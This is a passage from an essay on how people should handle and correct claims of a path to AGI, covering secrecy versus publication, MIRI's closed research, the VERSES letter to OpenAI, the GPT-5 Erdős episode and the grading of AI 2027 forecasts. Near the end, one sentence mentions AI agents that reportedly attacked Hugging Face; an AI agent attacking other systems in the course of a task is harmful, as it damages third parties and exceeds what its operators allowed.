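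Bostrom's definition covers only true information. A design that doesn't work is not an information hazard, and the engineer doesn't know whether hers works.

### The case for telling nobody

Some people who believe they know what today's AI lacks have decided to keep it to themselves. They reason that sharing a correct idea would bring AGI a little sooner, which they think is dangerous, and that sharing a wrong one would achieve nothing. They would reconsider only if some safety research depended on the idea.

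This leaves out the value of finding out that the idea is wrong. Most such ideas are, and a person who learns it in a week doesn't spend five years on a dead end. Let p be the probability that the design works, A the harm done by speeding up AGI, and R the value of a refutation. Publishing is better than telling nobody when (1 − p)R is greater than pA, or:

p < R / (A + R)

Suppose the harm is a thousand times as large as the value of a refutation. The threshold is then about 0.1%. Someone whose design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working should publish it and let people find the mistake, while someone with a 1 in 100 chance should not. (A person who expects AGI to do more good than harm would not count speeding it up as a harm at all.)

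The engineer has to estimate p herself, and her estimate is likely to be too high because she would have fixed any flaw she could see. The formula will then favor keeping quiet about an idea that threatens nobody. She can get most of R without publishing, because one competent critic may be enough to find the flaw. The argument for silence is therefore a decent reason not to publish a promising design, but it doesn't justify hiding the design from everyone.

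Publishing a wrong idea can also do some harm. Bostrom describes a "signalling hazard", in which able researchers avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they don't want to be mistaken for one. Another grand theory of intelligence posted online adds slightly to this hazard.

A blunter piece of advice is to build a small version, on the view that it is safe to experiment with. This is useful, because a designer finds mistakes faster by experiment than by argument. On the same view, someone who can't build one is probably not good enough at machine learning to be right, so she can publish without worrying. That conclusion is hasty, because she may lack money or computers rather than skill. Some methods also work only at a large scale, and a small version of one of these would show neither that the design was good nor that it was safe.

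### How long a secret lasts

The opposite view is that the engineer should assume that other people have had the same idea or soon will. Nearly all of them will think it might work and do nothing more. But only one of them needs to publish it, mention it to the right person or start building, and the engineer will probably get no warning.

If there is a one-in-five chance each year that someone else finds the idea and acts on it, the odds that it stays unused for three years are about even. That limits both the harm she does by publishing, since she only brings forward something that was going to happen, and what she gains by waiting. A year's delay is worth having if somebody uses it to work on safety, but if she has told nobody, only she can do that work on her particular design.

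Whether she should publish depends largely on who could use the idea. If it needs a computing cluster that only a few companies own, those companies employ many people looking for the same thing, and her silence may not delay them much. If a university group could apply it to a freely available model for $5,000, publishing would give it to thousands of people who would not otherwise have had it. She should be much more reluctant to publish in the second case, even if she thinks the idea is equally likely to work in both.

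### Ten people with the same idea

If several people do hold the idea, a further problem arises even when all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can act alone, and each decides by estimating whether the action would do good. Some will overestimate the benefit. Whoever overestimates it most will act, and the others can't undo the action.

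Suppose that publishing the design would be harmful, that ten people hold it, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. The chance that a given person stays quiet is 0.9. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that someone publishes is about 65%. In general, for N people who each have a probability p of making the mistake:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

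To bring the group's risk down to 10%, each of the ten could be wrong only about 1% of the time. The 65% figure assumes their mistakes are independent. People who read the same papers and talk to the same friends tend to make the same mistakes, and if all ten always judged alike, the risk would fall to 10%.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. The simplest way to follow it is to talk to the others. If all ten voted, and publication needed at least six votes, the chance that six or more would independently make the same mistake is about 0.015%. But the engineer may not know who the others are, and to find out she would have to start describing the idea.

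She can also correct for the problem on her own by asking what she would believe if everyone else who had the idea had judged it too dangerous to publish. Bostrom and colleagues work through a version of the model in which benefits and errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person is able to act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate of the benefit is above zero, but if four people are able to, each should act only if her estimate is above 1.

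The same arithmetic is a reason not to give everyone a veto. If publication would be good, and each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

Joseph Rotblat's case shows how hard this is in practice. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. Others may well have done the same. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and by Bostrom and colleagues' account this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. Although he had told only a few people, in private and for good reasons, he couldn't take the idea back.

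*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without general consent have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule. But it is a weaker defense of publishing a dangerous design than of most things mavericks do, because publication can't be reversed.

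There is another reason not to apply the model mechanically. If nobody has published the engineer's idea, others are at least as likely to have tried it and found that it didn't work as to have kept it secret out of caution, since people seldom write up their failures. If it didn't work, she could publish it safely and save the next person some time.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI tried systematic secrecy. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety in some specific way. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand and control, but it feared that success might also show others how to build more powerful systems. It was not claiming a path to AGI.

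Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said he couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors, which makes results more trustworthy without making computers any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, he thought it should publish them widely. Probability theory doesn't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it helped people invent the machine learning that does.

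He also thought secrecy would help the researchers think. Some had noticed that they were avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share. They reported thinking more freely on retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. These reports are evidence of how the researchers felt, but they don't show that the ideas were better.

MIRI expected the policy to deprive it of some outside criticism, make it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, and give donors less information. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the policy was useful, if only because other researchers would see its results. OpenAI wrote in its charter, published the same year, that it also expected to publish less for reasons of safety and security.

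In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's work remained private.

Plenty of open research fails too, so it would be unfair to blame secrecy for the failure. The fear about donors seems to have been exaggerated, because MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone in 2020 and saw no need for a formal fundraiser that winter. The lasting harm is to other researchers, who can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right and so may repeat the work or avoid a sound theory.

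MIRI has since put policy and public communication ahead of research. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its new chief executive, set out these priorities and called candour a good default. That candour is about how dangerous MIRI thinks AI is, and an organisation can be frank about a danger while withholding technical results.

### Checking an idea that nobody can see

People who talk about a secret path to AGI irritate their colleagues, with some reason. Because they don't explain the idea, others can't show why it fails, and the claimants can go on being worried, or feeling important, indefinitely. It is reasonable to ask them to at least name a date or a result that would count against the idea.

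The engineer could say, for example, that if her diagnosis is right, then by the end of 2028 no system built in the present way will be able to learn a new job over several months. If one can, she was wrong about what was missing. This prediction reveals something about where she thinks the gap is, but not how she would close it. A prediction that her own method will work is harder to test while she refuses to let anybody try it.

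An engineer who writes her predictions down and locks them away may keep herself honest, but outsiders can't know what she wrote or when. A cryptographic hash solves most of this. It is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and in practice nobody can work back from the string to the text or find a different text with the same string. The engineer publishes the string now and the file later, and anyone can confirm that the two match. She should also say how many such files she has. Otherwise she could publish strings for a hundred contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

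A sealed prediction shows that the claimant had the idea early, but not that the idea is safe or that anyone should help her in the meantime.

### A letter in The New York Times

VERSES, a company in Vancouver, publicized its claim of an AGI breakthrough. On 19 December 2023 it printed a letter to OpenAI's board in a full-page advertisement in The New York Times, as VERSES's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough* confirms. It also put up a billboard outside OpenAI's headquarters that read "Got AGI? Would you like to?", according to DailyAI's *VERSES claims AGI breakthrough in open letter to OpenAI* (2023).

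In *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, Gabriel René, the chief executive of VERSES, invoked the assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter. In that clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does. "We believe VERSES qualifies for your assistance," René wrote. He began the letter with a remark Sam Altman had made at Cambridge seven weeks earlier, that reaching AGI would take another breakthrough beyond language models, and said that VERSES had such a breakthrough.

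The method was active inference. Karl Friston, a well-known neuroscientist and the company's chief scientist, had pioneered it. An active inference agent uses a model of the world to predict what it will observe, then revises the model or acts on the world to reduce the difference between prediction and observation. The calculations tend to become impossibly long as problems grow, but René claimed that an "internal breakthrough" addressed this. He wrote that the new agents matched and often surpassed the best deep learning systems with orders of magnitude less data.

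He offered no evidence for this. The letter reports no test scores, describes no experiments and names no system that VERSES had beaten. Wright (2023), in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*, noticed on the day the letter appeared that it contained little technical detail.

The company's press release was more cautious than the letter, which reported "matching" leading systems as an achievement. In the release, VERSES (2023) said that its agents "may soon be able to match and surpass" those systems, and that it expected to share validation tests in the coming months. VERSES also warned investors that the evidence might prove inaccurate and that OpenAI might not validate the approach. Listed companies routinely print such warnings, so they don't show that VERSES doubted itself. The difference between "matching" and "may soon" is stronger evidence of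 doubt, because the company published both on the same day.

Researchers had very little to examine, and OpenAI does not appear to have replied in public. Users of OpenAI's discussion forum responded in a thread called *VERSES Declares Path to AGI, Now What?* One thought the claim sounded like hype and wondered what the data showed. Another said that a company close to AGI wouldn't need a paid advertisement, because a demonstration would work better. These were not expert reviews, but even non-experts could see that evidence was missing.

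By spring 2026 VERSES had products to sell, but none resembled AGI. René resigned in February for what VERSES (2026) called personal reasons, and his interim successor talked about raising revenue from financial firms. In April the company licensed two products to Prodigii, a long-standing partner: Genius, a platform for making predictions and decisions under uncertainty, and AXIOM, a model which it described as the world's first "digital brain" (VERSES, 2026). Prodigii agreed to pay $350,000 upfront and at least $125,000 a quarter for ten years, a minimum of about $5.35 million.

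The deal lasted less than two months. On 18 June, VERSES (2026) announced that it was stopping its AI work because it lacked the capital to continue. Friston resigned and the licence ended.

The collapse does not refute active inference, because a company can run out of money while its science is sound. The licence would not have been evidence of a path to AGI even if it had survived, since software can be worth $350,000 to a business without being generally intelligent. But the record does count against the letter, because two and a half years is long enough to turn a breakthrough that already outperformed deep learning into a demonstration that would persuade investors to keep funding the work.

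### Who decides what counts as close

Even a much better claimant than VERSES would have had trouble using the assist clause. The charter doesn't specify who decides whether a project is close to AGI, or whether it is value-aligned and safety-conscious. In practice OpenAI would decide, but it would have a conflict of interest, because saying yes would require it to stop competing. The claimant could hardly judge its own case either, because it would gain OpenAI's help.

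The charter says that OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but gives a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger. VERSES never claimed such odds, so by its own account it didn't qualify. René wrote that the company had found a promising path and was "still in the early stages".

The clause was meant to stop two leading projects from skipping safety precautions to beat each other. René left out the sentence before it, which Wright quotes. In that sentence, OpenAI says it feared a race late in AGI development without time for safety precautions. VERSES and OpenAI were not in such a race, and René was mainly asking for an evaluation and help with research.

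An independent evaluator could settle part of the matter by measuring what a system does now, on tasks that neither company had seen. But a two-year chance of success is a forecast, and experts have a poor record at forecasting AGI. A better trigger would be a set of results that OpenAI published in advance, with an outside body to confirm that a project had reached them. Without such a trigger, as a user in the forum thread noticed, the clause has the odd side effect of encouraging any company that thinks it has a path to AGI to announce it loudly.

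It is doubtful that the promise still binds OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. Former employees and outside experts asked two state attorneys general to stop the change. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* summarises their argument that the board of the non-profit controlling OpenAI had a legal duty, enforceable by the attorneys general, to pursue the non-profit's charitable purpose, and that it was unclear whether the new corporation would honour the assist clause.

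OpenAI reorganised later that year, and the clause is still in its charter. But the charter is a public statement of principles, and a small company would struggle to show that OpenAI owed it anything under the clause. If Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the clause may no longer apply, because no other project can now come close to AGI "before we do".

### Choosing a channel

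The engineer has better options than an advertisement or permanent silence.

| Channel | What it gives away | What she gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two private critics | The whole design, to them | A quick refutation, if there is one | They may repeat it, use it or be too polite |
| A trusted evaluator | What the system can do | A result that strangers can believe | She needs a working system |
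| A preprint | The whole design, to everyone | Many critics, and credit for the idea | She can't withdraw it |
| An advertisement | Only the claim | Attention, perhaps investors | Nobody can check anything |

Private review should usually come first, because most designs will fail there with almost no harm done. The critic needs to see everything, since the flaw may be in the part the claimant holds back. A good critic knows the field well, gains nothing if the design works, and enjoys finding mistakes. Each additional reader adds less criticism than the last but about the same risk of a leak, so two good critics are better than twenty acquaintances.

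Safety researchers disagree about what a safe system would be, and some would want to build this one, so they are less suitable advisers than they seem. The engineer's promise to stop if they object also offers limited protection, because other groups could carry on with the same idea, and the engineer's colleagues, by then hoping for fame and prizes, could leave to join them.

If the design survives criticism, the next step is to build a small working system and find an evaluator who can run hidden tests and publish the scores without the code. Even the scores may attract imitators, so if the result is strong enough to alarm the critics, the claimant should show it first to the evaluator, a safety group and perhaps a government office. Far more often, the critics will find the idea interesting and nobody will think it dangerous, and a preprint is then suitable.

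VERSES could have taken the second route in 2023 without revealing any trade secrets. René claimed that the company's agents matched deep learning with far less data. An outside group could have given both kinds of system the same small amount of data on unfamiliar tasks and compared the results.

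## Correcting a claim that may be wrong

Private critics and hidden tests won't catch every mistake, so some people will sincerely announce a path to AGI and be wrong. Listeners can fairly expect them to make their mistakes easy to find and to admit them when somebody finds one, but not to always be right about an open question.

### Before anyone knows the outcome

Someone who makes a claim about AGI should say how confident she is and what result would show she was wrong. She should also disclose what she stands to gain and give outsiders a way to test the claim.

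*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, records that Victor Taelin, who runs a programming start-up called HOC, offered to bet up to "100k" that HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. This is a strange definition, since a program might do that and nothing else, but it made the forecast easy to judge false. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. The grader called this mostly false and complained that it was hard to judge because AI's abilities are uneven.

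State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) shows a good routine for forecasters. Each prediction in this annual review names an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. The forecasters grade it in the next edition with a short justification and leave the original wording unchanged. In the 2026 edition, they graded ten forecasts and found two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% without the partial hits and 70% with them, and the forecasters themselves advise readers to be suspicious of partial hits.

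Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones are useful even when they are unlikely. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Anyone who publishes a detailed forecast will almost certainly have something to correct. If readers punish forecasters for these errors but excuse vaguer forecasts, they encourage vague forecasting.

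### After the claim fails

When a claim turns out to be wrong, the claimant owes a prompt correction to the people who heard it. She should explain how the error happened, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the same error affects her other claims. She should also be less confident in future claims, at least those of the same kind.

The hardest part of correcting a claim is usually reaching the people who saw it, since a startling claim reaches more people than its correction. If a million people see a post and only 50,000 of them see the correction, the other 950,000 may go on believing the original claim. A claimant who used a company account, a press briefing or a newspaper advertisement should issue the correction through the same channel.

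How much more she owes depends on how she came to be wrong:

- An honest mistake is one that survived the checks a competent person would have made. A correction and an explanation are enough.
- Carelessness means skipping an easy check. A careless claimant should also change how she works.
- Deception means saying something she knows is false, or claiming a confidence she doesn't have. Other people then have reason to recheck her earlier work, and to want proof of anything she says later.

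Outsiders can rarely know what a speaker believed, though they can often tell that the claim would have been easy to check. A critic who can show only that the speaker was careless shouldn't accuse them of lying.

### Ten problems that were already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke reported results from OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten problems "listed as open", with "significant partial progress" on eleven more, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

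Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. He explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Sellke had accurately described the problems as "listed as open", but Weil called them "previously unsolved", which presented the results of a literature search as ten discoveries. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers had echoed the claim.

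Rivals mocked OpenAI. Ha (2025), in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*, quotes Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as saying that OpenAI's people had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards", while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing". Bloom, who had no competing product, explained what GPT-5 had actually done, which neither of them did in these remarks.

The episode looks like carelessness, since one message to Bloom would have prevented it and nothing suggests that Weil knew the problems had been solved. He deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the "Sparks" paper and also promoted the results, acknowledged that GPT-5 had found only existing solutions, though he maintained that searching the literature is hard. Deleting a false post stops it from spreading but leaves earlier readers uninformed and makes the original wording harder to check. Leaving the post up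 with a correction attached would have been better.

Some critics then made their own mistake. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, the model had found references, and Weil, not the model, described them as new solutions. Finding a proof that the keeper of the list had missed is useful work. Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier", but one executive's post is weak evidence for that.

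Two amateurs soon made a similar mistake and handled it better. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student in his early twenties, posted a proof of Problem 333 on Bloom's site. He and his friend Liam Price had obtained it from a language model, and said that "to the best of our knowledge" no model had resolved an Erdős problem by itself before. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. He said he had now fallen for this twice and found it "quite gut-wrenching".

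Barreto had said he was uncertain, and he corrected himself on the same site the same day. He also explained what had gone wrong, though he might have learned that the first time it happened. By 4 January he and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728. This time nobody found an earlier proof, and a second AI tool confirmed the logic.

The results since then have been much stronger:

- In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used AI to examine 700 problems listed as open. It solved four and found old solutions to nine more, and it reported the two groups separately, which Weil had failed to do.
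- In May another DeepMind team said that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems by itself, at a few hundred dollars each.
- On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane.
- In August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances, including solutions to three Erdős problems.

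Quanta Magazine calls the unit distance result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. This time OpenAI asked experts before publishing, possibly because of its embarrassment in October. It released the proof with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on it and its importance. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to one of the field's best journals if a human had written it.

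Successes like these don't show how often the models fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 652 unsolved problems among the 1,217 on Bloom's site. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 of the unsolved problems for their interest and difficulty, and five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem to settle them. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%.

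Weil's post was false when he wrote it, and later models can't make it true. But if anyone concluded from his error that AI couldn't solve open problems, the unit distance result proved them wrong within seven months.

### "It's been ten years"

At the 1984 panel on AI's inflated expectations, Roger Schank recalled that his colleague Eugene Charniak had kept telling him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that the problems were fun and that he thought he could solve them in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he admitted, according to the transcript by McDermott and colleagues. He called Charniak a wise man and said he now thought he might not solve the problems in fifty years.

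Schank named the critic who was right, which is unusual. He also greatly changed his estimate, explaining that he kept discovering why the problems were hard. He thought researchers who had promised so much now had to produce working systems, but he worried that people were leaving the hard problems for commercial work just as he was learning how hard they were.

Schank's correction had weaknesses. He spoke to fellow researchers, but the people who paid for the work were the most likely to have relied on his promises. He also waited the full ten years, though he must have known well before then that he was behind. And he never listed what he had promised. Computers now handle language in ways hardly anyone expected in 1984, so "fifty years" may have been too pessimistic for some of his problems, but nobody can check this without a list of what they were.

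Schank's original error was probably an honest misjudgment of how hard the work would be. It was a little worse because Charniak had correctly warned him, and Schank had replied that the problems were fun.

### Marking *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. They concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

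| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The software score rose 2.5 points from 72%, when the AI Futures Project had expected it to rise 13. The Project had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025. It explained to a reader that it had made that estimate before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

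People who grade their own predictions can choose a flattering average, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put a lower one at the top. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Because seven of the 15 were about computing power, they averaged by category instead. They also admitted that a graph they had circulated contained an error. The length of coding task that AI could complete had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace their model should have produced.

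The critic who had found the problem with the graph was a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He took apart the model behind the scenario's dates in mid-2025, and his main target was a curve for the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. It starts at 15 minutes and doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is therefore:

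T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

T never reaches 45 months, however large n becomes, so the curve reaches infinity within that time from any starting point. When a Reddit user replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most common arrival date for superhuman programmers was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The early dates therefore come from the assumed shape of the curve. titotal found little evidence for that shape and pointed out that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain.

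Lifland and Kokotajlo paid him a $500 bounty. They agreed the graph was unrepresentative and dropped one of their arguments, but still thought superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also said no better model existed, which is a weak defence, because the best available model can still be too poor to rely on. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

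The good marks don't make the curve right. The scenario's first year mostly continued existing trends, while its startling claims are about what happens after AI takes over AI research. A forecaster can be 65% right about revenue and test scores and still be wrong about those later claims.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace from 65% to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also listed what they had got wrong. China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had assumed. Their biggest error was about how much the public would worry about AI, though they wondered whether they had picked a poor survey to measure it. They disclosed that they had also removed old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which they had done badly, so not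 all of the rise comes from faster progress.

### Dated revisions

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows how Kokotajlo and Lifland each changed their estimates of the date by which AGI would have an even chance of arriving.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
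| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of the entries are reconstructions. The 2070 figure, for example, is a guess based on Kokotajlo's estimate of a 30% chance by 2040. Even so, few people who make claims about AGI have published anything comparable, and the table is not entirely flattering to him. His date moved about 40 years nearer between 2018 and 2022, then more than three years further away during 2025.

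Kokotajlo's team published the clarification because newspapers had misreported how its forecast had changed. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was typical. Several papers had compared the scenario's date of 2027 with the date the team's new model gave when every parameter was set to its median. But 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, and his median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. The mode and median can easily differ, since someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it more likely than not that AGI will come later.

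Lifland and colleagues conceded that they hadn't displayed their old medians very prominently. They understated the problem, since they had put 2027 in the title and the median in a footnote. Readers remember titles, so a claimant who picks a striking one should expect to spend a lot of time correcting the impression it leaves.

### Claims that keep receding

In mid-2025, a member of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AI to cause a catastrophe, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) that people with this expectation pause and seriously reconsider if things in January 2028 feel "basically like" they did in 2025. The member compared warnings about AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but is really looping, because each year the danger seems closer and more urgent but does not arrive.

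The post also suggests that some of the dread comes from early emotional pain. That may or may not be true of the people concerned, but it has no bearing on what machines will do. More usefully, the post observes that *AI 2027* might influence its own outcome. If nothing dramatic happens by 2028, believers can say that the warning worked. The post therefore asks them to say in advance how a world where the warning worked would differ from one where it was wrong.

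The first person to reply objected to the year, because most of the people he knew with short timelines thought AGI most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037 and so would expect an uneventful 2028. The objection is fair, since a missed date should count less against someone who gave it a lower probability. Suppose a listener is undecided between a believer and a sceptic, and the sceptic gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If the believer gives it 30% and it doesn't arrive, the listener's confidence in the believer should fall from 50% to about 42%, because 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.97) is about 0.42. If the believer had said 80%, it should fall to about 17%.

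Judging every believer by the same year is therefore a poor test. Each could instead publish a probability that AGI will arrive in each year, and others could work out how much a year without it counts against that forecast. "Basically like it does today" also needs a measure, such as whether companies still employ people to write most of their software. Without one, believers and sceptics will probably both think in 2028 that they were right.

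A forecaster who never revised a date would be ignoring the evidence, so revision alone isn't evasion. It becomes suspicious when the date always moves later and the forecaster's confidence never falls. Kokotajlo's record doesn't fit that pattern, because his dates have moved in both directions and became slightly earlier again in 2026.

The August update will make future grading harder, because Lifland and colleagues' forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Stating this is an improvement, since they had previously implied that they were allowing for slowdowns without ever agreeing among themselves about it. But companies have since begun to delay training, and if AGI is late, Lifland and colleagues can say that this assumption didn't hold. They would then have to estimate how many months the delays added, preferably before the deadline passes.

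Other claims have no date by which they can be checked. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading noticed that the two could grade predictions about revenue and test scores, but not the claim that a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the goals its makers intended. Nobody can refute that claim until something goes badly wrong. Claims that a system "really understands", or never will, have the same problem.

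### When the sceptics are wrong

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 expecting to hear about malaria nets and animal welfare, and was surprised to find most people talking about AI. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from the poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". The people he met at the conference included Chris Olah, who later helped found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who later shaped Claude's personality.

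His explanation of the error is more useful than his apology. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed. He also disliked anything that sounded like futurism. He would once have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual economic growth outright, and now regards it with "extreme skepticism".

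Matthews describes his error carefully. He says that in 2015 he should have taken seriously the possibility that AI would become hugely important, not that he should have accepted everyone's fears. The correction still has weaknesses. It came 11 years later, in his own newsletter rather than in Vox. He also works for the grant-maker once called Open Philanthropy, which funds a great deal of AI safety work, so he now has an interest in thinking well of people who work on AI safety. He discloses the connection in passing.

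Matthews's new rule, to trust the community that was right, also calls for caution. He praises the forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made for 2025, but they finished third and fourteenth out of 421 people in a survey that Epoch AI analysed, so he picked two of the best. The typical participant, who was also rather worried about AI, predicted most AI test scores well but expected leading AI companies to earn $16 billion a year, when they actually earned $30.4 billion. Participants also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Matthews says that most of the predictions in a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned out right. A 2026 scorecard of that report, *Situational Awareness*, is less favourable, putting AI revenue behind Aschenbrenner's forecast and leaving his prediction of AGI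 by 2027 open.

Sceptics should also say beforehand what would change their minds. Gary Marcus did so when he predicted that no single system would complete more than four of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of 2025. He was right: by his count, Astra had managed only one or two in September 2026, months after the deadline. But nobody could test his criticism of *AI 2027* as a "work of fiction". The scenario makes many testable predictions, so a critic could name the ones he expects to fail.

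Another sceptic published a list of forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027* because he realised that he couldn't claim credit at Christmas 2027 for predictions he had never published. One forecast is that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving", a term that could be defined. Another is that "nothing particularly scary happens", which is harder to judge. Some people would say that OpenAI's agents already proved it wrong when they attacked Hugging Face, while others would not have found the attack scary. Critics are right to object when companies use such vague wording, and the same objection applies here.

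What a critic owes after dismissing a true claim depends on what he said. Suppose a stranger announces a path to AGI without evidence and turns out to be right. A critic who wrote that there was no evidence was correct and has nothing to retract. If he wrote that the method couldn't work, he made a claim of his own and owes the same correction as any other claimant who was wrong. If he called the stranger a crank, he owes an apology as well.

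A critic who helped to discredit a true warning owes more than an admission of error, because people may have stayed unprepared on his advice. He should publish the correction where he published the dismissal, and name the people he dismissed. He may have done much of the damage in private, by advising a funder to reject an application or an editor to ignore a letter, and he should write to them too. If the person who gave the warning lost a job or a grant over it, he can at least recommend them for the next one. He should also read that person's next warning before deciding whether to believe it.

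### Where the law comes in

Most of these duties are only moral. US law applies mainly when someone makes a false statement of fact to get money. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets, settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had falsely claimed that its software learned from clients' personal data to choose investments. The firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

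In a more serious case, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud in April 2025. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

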